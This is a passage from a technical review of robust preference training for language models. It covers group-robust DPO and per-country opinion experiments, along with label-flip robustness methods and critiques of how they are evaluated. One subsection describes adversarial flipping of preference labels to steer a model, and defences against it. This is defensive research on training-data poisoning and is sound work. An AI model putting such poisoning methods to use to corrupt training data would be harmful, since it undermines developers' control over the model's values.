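Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. Each step draws one pair at random and multiplies the weight of its group by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss, $\eta$ a step size, $N$ the number of pairs and $N_g$ the number from that group. The algorithm rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, then takes a gradient step on the pair's loss, scaled by $w_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups coming up less often. In the two-group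 example, a pair from B comes up in one step out of ten, so its factor is 10.

This compensation makes training noisier. Ramesh and colleagues prove a bound on the error that falls with the square root of the number of steps but grows with the square root of $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. They assume a convex loss, which holds when developers train only the last layer of the model.

GRPO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause. Suppose one group's members choose inconsistently, giving the less popular answer 20% of the time. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.50 on their pairs, while its loss on a consistent group could approach zero. GRPO would keep moving weight to the inconsistent group, although the model has nothing more to learn there.

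Ramesh and colleagues first test GRPO on artificial data with two groups and 300 preference pairs, using 20 random seeds. They compare it with ordinary training and with importance sampling, which gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. When the groups differ only in size, GRPO barely improves on importance sampling. It improves more when one group's preferences are also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

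In the main version of these experiments, the two groups' reward formulas, as printed, multiply out to the same function, so both groups prefer the same responses. The groups differ in the order of the features that describe those responses, which prevents one set of parameters from fitting both. An appendix includes a version in which the features are identical and the groups' preferences differ, as in the two-group example. In that version, the DPO form of GRPO has the lowest worst-group error. A second form, which uses a different loss called identity preference optimization (IPO), reduces the worst-group loss but picks worse responses than ordinary IPO for the worst-off group.

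### The five-country experiment

For real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues turn to GlobalOpinionQA, an Anthropic dataset of 2,554 survey questions that records what share of people in each country chose each answer. They select five countries:

| Country | Questions | Approximate number in the 10% test split | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 57 | 6 points |
| Egypt | 570 | 57 | 6 points |
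| India | 376 | 38 | 7 points |
| China | 309 | 31 | 8 points |
| Japan | 712 | 71 | 5 points |

The standard errors were calculated for this report. For each question, the preferred response is the country's most popular answer and the rejected one is another answer picked at random. The prompt gives the country's name and the options, and the model replies with a letter. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tune Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on the most popular answers, then compare IPO with its group-robust form over five seeds.

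They report that the robust form has a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group preference accuracy, and that it narrows the gap between the best and worst countries. They plot these results but don't give the numbers in the text. Both methods use the IPO loss, which pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about robust DPO.

Every country appears in training, and the random split keeps the proportions about the same in the test set. The only "shift" is that the score uses just the country with the lowest accuracy. A robustness gain would be the method's lead in worst-group accuracy minus its lead in average accuracy. This would show whether the method helps the worst-scoring countries more than others or is better everywhere.

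The training procedure also favours the robust method on this measure. Ramesh and colleagues lower the learning rate of ordinary IPO when its average validation loss stops improving, but for the robust version they monitor the worst group's loss. Part of the robust version's advantage could therefore come from monitoring the quantity that is later tested. Training ordinary IPO with the same rule would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

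The worst-performing groups are numbers 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, two of the three countries with the most data. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the base model, which already struggles with these groups before preference training. This is consistent with the country names removing the direct conflict between countries. Without that conflict, the reweighting shifts effort towards the countries that the model finds hard, and no small group needs protection from being outvoted.

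*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to protect small groups. It leaves the sample weights unchanged and evaluates each response relative to the rewards typical of its own preference group. The method builds on group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is also abbreviated GRPO but does not involve annotator groups.

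### Disagreement within a country

The five-country experiment assigns each country a single opinion, so an answer becomes the preferred response whether 51% or 90% of people chose it, and the data omit everyone else's opinions. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) to try to preserve those minority opinions. The model first predicts an opinion, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a response that expresses it. One part of the loss matches the predicted opinions to the country's survey results. The other is a DPO loss that compares responses after the opinion has been fixed, so that pairs from people with opposite views no longer conflict.

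The training dialogues use GlobalOpinionQA questions that GPT-3.5 paraphrased, with 469 for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. Preferred opinions follow each country's survey shares, and rejected ones are random. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's opinions and the survey, which is zero for a perfect match. "Fine-tuned" refers to the model before preference training.

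| Country | Model | Fine-tuned | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO makes the match worse than it was before preference training in all six cases. Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting pairs whose losses offset each other. They show that DPO's margins grow for majority opinions, while its margins for minority opinions stay negative and keep falling.

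The size of the effect also follows from DPO's optimal solution. Under their construction, an opinion with survey share $p$ beats one with share $q$ in a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of comparisons between the two, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward of $r = \log p$. If the fine-tuned model already reproduces the survey shares, multiplying its probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ makes them proportional to $p^{1+1/\beta}$. In one of their questions, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of respondents chose one answer and 24% chose another. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting though not necessarily theirs, fully trained DPO would favour the first by about 11,000 to 1. DPO is designed to find the response with the highest reward, so it turns a modest majority into near unanimity even when the training data represent the population perfectly.

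For the same question, GDPO produced the answer "very bad job", which 8% of respondents chose, and Yao and colleagues present this as a sign that GDPO represents minorities. A single sample cannot establish that, since a model that always gave this answer would represent the country badly. The distances in the table are better evidence.

GDPO's test has no distribution shift, because the training and test opinions follow the same surveys. It also needs a separate model for each country and data with explicit opinions. However, it can detect a failure that reweighting countries cannot. A model could be equally accurate in all five countries that Ramesh and colleagues used and still express only the most popular view in each.

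### When a group is missing from training

In the earlier example with groups A and B, removing B leaves the same training data whether B agrees with A on every pair or disagrees on a fifth of them. Any method, robust or not, therefore produces the same model in both cases. If that model has learned A's preferences perfectly, it scores 100% for B in the first case and 80% in the second. Reweighting does not help, because it multiplies the losses of pairs in the dataset, and the dataset has no pairs from B.

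GRPO's worst-case guarantee can still cover a missing group if that group is a mixture of groups in the training data. Suppose half the people in the missing group C choose as group A does and half choose as group B does, and both A and B are in the training data. The loss on C is then the average of the losses on A and B, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. This requires that C has the same prompts as A and B and that the model is not told which group it is serving. If the prompt names the group, as in the five-country experiment, C's name is new to preference training, and the guarantee no longer applies.

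A model's pretraining text covers a named country such as Japan even when preference training leaves that country out. A good score on a held-out country may therefore come from the base model's knowledge rather than the robust objective. Researchers can check this by also testing the model before preference training.

Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Jian and Yang leave a whole group out. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on personalization, comes closer by training on preference data from a limited set of groups and then aligning a model to a target group that may have little data of its own. Ramesh and colleagues describe its mechanism as a trained module that chooses which examples of a group's preferences to put in the prompt. Because the target group supplies a few examples, the test measures how quickly a method adapts, whereas a robust DPO model gets no such examples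 after training.

Other researchers train and test on the same countries. *PRISM*, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, collects ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked with language models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fine-tunes reward models for seven of these countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on each country's data and evaluates them on preferences from the same country. Such a test can measure how well a model learns Chilean preferences from Chileans, but not how well it would do in Peru if no Peruvians had contributed.

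GlobalOpinionQA already has the data for a true hold-out. Researchers could train on four countries, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each country. All of the held-out country's questions could go into the test because none are needed for training, which would reduce the standard error from about 5 points to under 2 for Japan and from about 8 to under 3 for China. Another model, trained on all five countries and tested only on questions it has not seen, would give the score that is possible with data from the missing country. Restricting the test to questions that the other countries also answered would keep the prompts fixed, so that only the group changes.

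### How researchers define the groups

All of these tests require someone to decide how to group people. Researchers who group by country assume that people in one country resemble each other more than they resemble people elsewhere, at least on the questions asked. This can hide a lot of variety. On Yao and colleagues' climate question, for example, 44% of respondents did not give the most popular answer.

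Demographic groups are finer, and *PRISM* records age, gender, religion, education and more. Participants describe themselves in a survey before they rate any responses, and *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing models, notes that these stated profiles need not match the preferences people show while rating. Combining these categories also shrinks the groups quickly. Five age bands, two genders and five religions would divide 1,500 people into 50 groups of 30 on average, and many would be almost empty.

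Groups can also be topics or tasks instead of annotators. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that GRPO could balance helpfulness and harmlessness, or mathematics and chemistry. The prompts in such groups hardly overlap, so changing the group proportions changes the prompts, and the test provides no information about people who want different answers to the same question.

Clusters of embeddings, the numerical vectors a model uses to represent text, need no information about annotators, so Jian and Yang could use them on data without recorded groups. But the clusters sort pairs by what the text is about. When two annotators disagree about the same pair, both of their labels end up in the same cluster, so the clusters would not reveal the minority in the two-group example.

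*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers the population's make-up from the comparisons, without explicit groups. Vote counts do not always determine that make-up. If 90% of the labels favour one response, 90% of people may always choose it, or everyone may choose it nine times out of ten. Repeated labels from the same people would distinguish the two cases.

Even well-chosen groups can look alike if they have nothing to disagree about in the responses they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, reports that standard methods struggle to learn cultural value differences from *PRISM* because its candidate responses are too similar, even though they come from 21 different models. If groups A and B disagreed on only 2% of the pairs, ignoring B entirely would lower B's score by 2 points, and most tests would not detect that.

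### Small groups and the worst-group score

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which is not about preference data, measures worst-group accuracy assuming the model does not know the group at test time. Ramesh and colleagues give the model the country's name, so their worst-group scores measure performance on an easier task.

In either setting, the score is the minimum of several noisy estimates, so it tends to fall below the true minimum. Suppose a model is exactly 70% accurate in each of the five countries. With the test splits above, its expected measured worst-group accuracy would be about 62%, and China would often come out worst just because it has the smallest test set. Adding groups lowers the expected minimum further. Averaging over training seeds does not remove this error if every seed uses the same test questions.

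Jian and Yang's results illustrate how noisy worst-group accuracy is in practice. They include a variant of their method that only reweights groups, and GRPO is a special case of this variant. On their equal-shares test, the variant's worst-group accuracy is 76.8% against 76.2% for DPO with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and both methods reach 83.4% with a model of about 1 billion. The standard deviations over three seeds are 0.9 to 2.1 points, five to six times those for average accuracy. The 0.6-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 1 point, so the experiment does not show that group reweighting helps.

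Their theory has the same weakness for small groups. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs from that group. Few datasets have that many. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 600 of *PRISM*'s participants come from representative samples in Britain and the United States, and 33 country studies averaging about 27 people each cover the rest of the world. *Drift* reports a maximum of 50 examples per person, too few to fit a reliable reward model for an individual.

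*PLURAL* (2026), another dataset of preferences from several countries, calls *PRISM*'s sample insufficient for training country-specific models. *PLURAL* has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, and Community Alignment, filtered to the same countries, has about 54,000 and 33,000 respectively. If researchers held out a tenth of the rows and the rows were independent, the standard error at 70% accuracy would be about 1.1 points for *PLURAL* and 0.6 to 0.8 points for Community Alignment. The rows are not quite independent because each person contributes many of them, so researchers should split the data by person and calculate the error from the number of people.

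## What do injected label flips test?

Label-flip tests measure how well a method tolerates wrong training labels. Researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of the training pairs, train the model, and test it on pairs with unaltered labels. They usually repeat this at several flip rates, from 0 up to 30 or 40%, to see how fast the method's score falls. In tests with reweighted rewards or annotator groups, researchers instead treat every training label as a true record of someone's preference.

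The test set is "clean" only in the sense that nobody flipped its labels on purpose. Errors already in the dataset remain in both the training and test data, and in the training data they add to the injected ones. If 10% of the original labels are randomly wrong and researchers flip 30% at random, 34% of the training labels end up wrong.

Which pairs are flipped matters as much as how many, so datasets with the same 30% flip rate can be very different. With uniform flips, every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. With pair-dependent flips, the chance varies with the content, for example with the length of the responses. With adversarial flips, someone picks the pairs to push the model in a particular direction.

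### How uniform flips change a preference

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and researchers then flip each label with probability $e$. A label in the corrupted data favours A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives $p' = 0.74$. The ideal margin for DPO equals the log-odds of the label, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. It keeps its sign because $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, which has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$ when $e < \tfrac12$.

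Label flips increase the amount of data needed to find the right answer. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove that the error of their method is at most of the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped, $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the number of model parameters. Keeping this bound the same as it would be without flips takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

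| Flip rate | Labels that favour A, if 90% did originally | Ideal margin | Pairs needed for the same error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | The bound does not apply |

Uniform label flips test whether a model overfits to noise. With enough data and a flip rate below 50%, a model trained on the flipped labels would rank every pair the same way as one trained on clean labels. In practice, each pair usually has a single label, and a flexible model can fit a wrong label instead of learning what similar pairs have in common.

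A change of values, by contrast, reverses the majority preference on some pairs, and more training data does not help with those. The label-change rate distinguishes such a change from uniform label flips. If the preferred response is the one that most people choose, uniform flips below 50% give a label-change rate of zero, because they corrupt individual labels without changing the majority preference.

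Flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so the corrupted labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels changes the log-odds to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of rewards fits all three, because Bradley–Terry requires the third to be the sum of the first two, 2.09.

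### The corrected loss in rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, rDPO, corrects for this distortion in the loss. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on the observed label, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e} = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

The second form follows because the two ordinary losses differ by the margin. Suppose a pair has a margin of 1 when the label is correct, and $e = 0.2$. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the observed label is correct and 1.65 if it is flipped. Averaged over the flips, it is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.31$, the same as the DPO loss on the correct label. This holds at every margin, so rDPO's loss on corrupted data equals, on average, DPO's loss on clean data.

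The correction only works with the right $e$, because the factor $e/(1-2e)$ rises from 0.13 at a flip rate of 10% to 0.33 at 20%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. Suppose the true rate is 20%, so that 74% of the labels favour A. If the researcher sets $e$ to 0.1, the ideal margin is 1.39 instead of the correct 2.20. Setting $e$ to 0.3 is worse, because no response could win more than 70% of the labels at that flip rate. The 74% is then impossible under the assumed noise, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

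Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If flips are uniform, this tuning does not require clean labels. Accuracy on corrupted validation labels is $e + (1-2e)a$, where $e$ is the flip rate and $a$ is the clean accuracy, so on average both accuracies rank candidate settings in the same order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that rates of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

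The same argument shows that rDPO's loss has no minimum on a pair with only one label, because 100% of that pair's labels agree. If the model can fit each pair separately, rDPO pushes it towards wrong labels harder than DPO does. The proof avoids this problem by assuming a log-linear policy, which corresponds to training only the last layer of the model, so it does not cover full fine-tuning.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare rDPO with conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023. The cDPO loss is $(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$, which equals $\ell(m) + e\,m$. It adds a multiple of the margin, whereas rDPO subtracts a multiple. For positive margins, cDPO has the same loss as the worst-case method of Jian and Yang, and it limits the model's confidence in each label. In the 74% example, its ideal margin is 0.59, because it shrinks a preference that the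 flips have already shrunk, which keeps the ranking but understates how strong the preference is.

Chowdhury and colleagues find, on IMDb movie reviews and Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, that high flip rates hurt DPO significantly and that rDPO holds up better than both DPO and cDPO. Later papers by other researchers report more mixed results.

### Dr. DPO and the meaning of a high loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating the flip rate. They distinguish low-quality responses (pointwise noise) from reversed labels (pairwise noise). To test pairwise noise, they fine-tune GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, use a sentiment classifier as the reward, and reverse the labels on a random 10, 30 or 40% of the pairs. With 10 or 30% flips, DPO moves away from the reference model more slowly and gets lower reward after one epoch.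 This fits the derivation, since opposing labels partly cancel. At 40%, lowering $\beta$ does not bring performance back to the level reached with clean data.

Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\right],$$

which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. Suppose two pairs both have a margin of 1 towards the correct response, but one has a flipped label. Their losses are 0.31 and 1.31, so with $\beta' = 1$ the pair with the correct label gets 2.7 times the weight, and with $\beta' = 0.5$ it gets 7.4 times. The method needs no flip rate, but it depends on the model having already learned the right direction from the other pairs. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight.

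KLDPO, from the reward-reweighting tests, does the reverse and gives more weight to pairs with higher loss. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the flipped pair would get about 22,000 times the weight of the correct one. Both methods start from a KL ambiguity set, and KLDPO uses the distribution in that set with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues' formula maximizes the log-likelihood over the set, which selects the distribution with the lowest loss, although they also describe their objective as a worst case.

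Whether a method should upweight or discount a high-loss pair depends on why the loss is high. The pair could come from a minority group whose views deserve more weight, or it could have a wrong label, and the loss is the same in both cases. A method that protects minorities by upweighting high-loss pairs should therefore do badly under label flips, and a method that discounts them should do badly on worst-group accuracy.

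### Uniform flips on safety data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, provide the fullest comparison under uniform flips. They train Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs labeled for safety, after randomly flipping 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels. Their method makes two changes to DPO:

- After the first 30% of training, it finds the few pairs in each batch whose labels conflict most with the model's margins and mixes in the loss for the opposite label.
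- It limits the influence of the highest losses in each batch by pulling them towards a threshold, without removing those pairs.

The win rate here is how often GPT-4.1 mini judges the model's response to be safer than the dataset's preferred response. The last two columns give the share of responses that a separate safety classifier, MD-Judge, labels unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flips | Unsafe, 30% |
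|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO has the best score in every column, followed by Dr. DPO. The robustness gain does not show how much of their lead comes from resistance to flips, because uniformly flipping a fraction $e$ of the test labels multiplies any lead in preference accuracy by $1-2e$. At 30% flips, a 10-point lead on the clean test becomes 4 points on the flipped one, which gives a robustness gain of 6 points whatever the reason for the lead. A more useful check is whether the lead grows as researchers flip more training labels.

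CompassDPO's lead over DPO in win rate shrinks from 15.7 points with no flips to 13.3 with 30% of labels flipped, and Dr. DPO's shrinks from 13.2 to 11.1. The share of unsafe responses supports CompassDPO somewhat more, since its lead grows from 44 to 47 points, while Dr. DPO's falls from 40 to 37. CompassDPO appears to be a better way than DPO to train on this dataset at any flip rate, but the evidence that it handles flips especially well is much weaker.

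DPO with clean labels also raised the win rate only about 3 points above the fine-tuned model's 41.1%, so label flips had only a small gain to remove. At 30% flips, DPO lost about three-quarters of that gain. With 2,989 test pairs, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.9 points. This is larger than many of the differences between DPO, cDPO and rDPO, and sampling noise probably explains why DPO's win rate goes up at 10% flips.

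Results on larger models also call for caution. With no injected flips, rDPO beats DPO on Llama-3-8B by 82.1% to 69.2%, while cDPO gets 59.5%. Errors in the original labels could explain this. But rDPO also pushes margins up and cDPO holds them down, so the same pattern would appear if one epoch of DPO were too little training. As evidence against undertraining, Liu and colleagues report that DPO's validation accuracy on Pythia stagnated or fell when they trained for three epochs. They also chose some of CompassDPO's settings using test-split results, while the baselines used settings recommended in earlier papers, so rDPO may not have used the true flip rate.

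### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that annotators do not make mistakes at a fixed rate. Long or confusing responses take more effort to compare, so errors should be more common there. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$, which a small logistic model predicts from features such as response length. The loss is

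$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x(1-p_\theta)\big],$$

where $p_\theta = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the observed label. This is the formula for $p'$ again, with a separate flip rate for each pair. When the predicted $\varepsilon_x$ is above one half, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite of the label.

The test uses a random logistic model, built from the same kinds of features, to assign each pair a flip probability, and it flips every pair above 0.8. The model is adjusted so that these pairs make up the desired share of the data. Because all of the selected pairs are flipped and no others are, $p'$ equals $1-p$ on the selected pairs, which completely reverses the preference. More data would not help DPO, because the corrupted labels consistently follow a different rule for one type of pair.

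The results fit this account. On HH_Golden, a dataset based on Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, the preferred and rejected responses are so different that DPO with Pythia-1B reaches 98.9% preference accuracy on clean labels. The table adds a calculated column for a model that learns the altered rule exactly and is tested on the same mix of pairs. A model that recovered the majority preference from uniform flips would stay at about 98.9% in every row.

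| Flip rate | DPO | Expected if the model learns the altered rule | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

DPO loses roughly one point of accuracy for every percentage point of labels flipped, as it would if it were learning the altered rule. On UltraFeedback, DPO falls from 61.8% at a 10% flip rate to 51.9% at 40%. At 40%, rDPO scores 47.7%, which is below chance, and FA-DPO scores 70.8%. With bigger models at the same flip rate, FA-DPO leads DPO by 14 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 16 on Mistral-7B. These leads grow with the flip rate, unlike those in the CompassDPO experiment.

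FA-DPO succeeds partly because the simulated errors are of a kind it anticipates. Xu, Ye and colleagues make the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but the flips still come from a logistic model of features that include length. A test in which errors depended on the prompt's topic or the annotator's tiredness would better show how FA-DPO handles errors it does not anticipate.

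No such method can tell from the data alone whether a pair's label was reversed or people really do prefer the other response, because replacing $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$ and $p_\theta$ with $1-p_\theta$ leaves the loss unchanged. FA-DPO resolves this ambiguity by first training the language model with ordinary DPO, which learns the pattern in the majority of pairs, and then treating systematic exceptions as errors. Without this warm-up, its accuracy on HH_Golden at 20% flips drops from 97–99% to 77–85%. If annotators really did prefer shorter answers among very long ones, FA-DPO might treat that preference as an error too.

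Preference accuracy and win rate also diverge in these experiments. On UltraFeedback at 40% flips, DPO's accuracy is close to chance, yet a judge prefers its responses to the fine-tuned model's 64% of the time. On HH_Golden at 10% flips, DPO still ranks 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its win rate drops from 87% to 34%.

### Adversarial flips

An attacker with access to the preference data can choose flips that all push the model in the same direction instead of cancelling out as random errors do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study defences against this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They corrupt 30% of 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset in three ways: at random, by targeting the pairs that most influence training, and by trying to steer the model towards a chosen target. They describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate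 of what happens in practice.

Their defences remove or downweight the most influential pairs, whether or not the labels look wrong. They measure success by the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained with DPO on clean data. When the flips fall on the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cuts the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this result worse. Against targeted flips, the penalty helps. It gives a divergence of 0.130 alone and 0.118 when combined with removal.

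The defences need an upper limit on the number of flips, much as rDPO needs a flip rate. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the defence discards good data if it is too high. Yang and colleagues find that with fewer flips the defence can do more harm than the attack. Their main experiments train a linear model on fixed text features, so the results may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned language model.

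### Are flips a good stand-in for annotator error?

Injected flips are a reasonable test because some annotation errors have nothing to do with values. People click the wrong button, lose concentration or misread a response. They would want the model to ignore these labels, so clean labels are the right ones to test against. Researchers also know which labels they corrupted, and they can easily add flips to any dataset at any rate.

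Uniform flips are a crude version of such errors, though, because they corrupt obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas a tired annotator is more likely to get a close one wrong. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for such mistakes by giving the worse of two nearly equal responses almost half the labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues remove UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal scores before injecting flips, which leaves the pairs on which real annotators would probably err least. Real annotators also disagree for reasons other than error, and a flip cannot represent a disagreement in which both sides are right.

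Kim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the label distribution should be the main reason to make DPO robust. They note that annotators are inconsistent and that reward models and LLM judges also make labeling errors. They are less concerned about prompts and responses, because developers can refresh both by repeating DPO with new samples.

The DPO-PRO method starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that one response is preferred, such as the share of votes it received. It assumes the true probability may differ from $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ and trains on the value in that range that gives the highest loss. This allowance is largest when $q$ is near one half, so the method restrains the model most where people disagree. With a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the allowance is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless one smooths the labels first.

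If the range around $q$ includes one half, the ideal margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. With a radius $\rho$ of 0.1, this happens whenever $q$ is between 35% and 65%. Flips move every preference towards one half, so at a flip rate of 30% the same radius gives a zero margin to every pair on which fewer than about 88% of people originally agreed. A large radius wastes information that a method with a good estimate of the flip rate could recover.

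In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues train Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and take the true label probabilities from a reward model. They apply the flips directly to these probabilities, using the formula for $p'$ above. Their method therefore trains on weakened preferences, without random wrong labels that the model could overfit. Each cell gives two win rates, the first judged by a reward model and the second by GPT-4o-mini.

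| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% / 43.8% | 28.2% / 36.2% | 21.8% / 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% / 44.9% | 29.1% / 38.8% | 21.4% / 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6% / 43.2% | 27.8% / 35.2% | 22.0% / 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3% / 41.7% | 27.7% / 33.3% | 23.2% / 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2% / 40.3% | 27.0% / 33.5% | 24.1% / 28.0% |

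The table shows Dr. DPO and ordinary DPO both scoring higher than all three versions of DPO-PRO at 30% flips, whichever judge is used. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level when a reward model is the judge. DPO-PRO does lead at 60%, but a flip rate above one half reverses the majority preference on every pair. Most labels are then wrong, so a method does well by learning little from them. The table does not include the model before preference training, which might have scored even higher.

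The second experiment uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. The model turns instructions such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into scoring rules for deciding whom health workers should call. Without flips, DPO wins 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, the order reverses: DPO wins 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%.

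This is weaker evidence for DPO-PRO than it looks, because corrupting the labels raised its win rate by almost 29 points. Flipped labels should not help a method that much, so chance probably plays a large part. The dataset has only 190 instructions, and if the test used a tenth of them, the standard error of the win rate would be about 11 points.

Both experiments corrupt the labels but keep the distribution of prompts the same. They can show whether DPO-PRO handles noisy labels, but not whether protection against new prompts is necessary.

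### Which method leads under which flips?

No method wins under every kind of flip, and the ranking changes between papers even when the flip rate is the same.

| Kind of flip | Data | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10–30% | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | CompassDPO, then Dr. DPO |
| Uniform, 30%, applied to probabilities | UltraFeedback | Dr. DPO |
| Uniform, 30%, applied to probabilities | Public health instructions | DPO-PRO |
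| Above one half (60%) | UltraFeedback | DPO-PRO |
| Pair-dependent, 10–40% | UltraFeedback, HH_Golden | FA-DPO |
| Adversarial, on influential pairs | Stanford Human Preferences | Removing those pairs |
| Adversarial, towards a target | Stanford Human Preferences | Removing influential pairs and penalizing movement from the start |

In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the method that performed best. But Dr. DPO also beats DPO in other groups' experiments, with a large lead in Liu and colleagues' tests and a small one in Kim and colleagues' at 30% flips. None of these experiments compares FA-DPO with CompassDPO, and the FA-DPO experiments leave out Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO rely on the model's margins to spot wrong labels, which works when the errors are scattered. When every long response has a reversed label, the model may learn the reversal before these methods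 can detect it, so their lead under uniform flips is weak evidence of how they would do on FA-DPO's test.

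## What does changing the prompts or tasks test?

Label-flip tests corrupt the training labels but do not change the prompts. Researchers can also train on clean data and evaluate the model on different prompts, because users will ask about things the training data does not cover. The change can be as small as replacing one word with a synonym, as Jian and Yang do, or as large as replacing chat requests with a mathematics exam. The exam also changes how answers are judged, so it is a different kind of test.

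### New prompts and new standards

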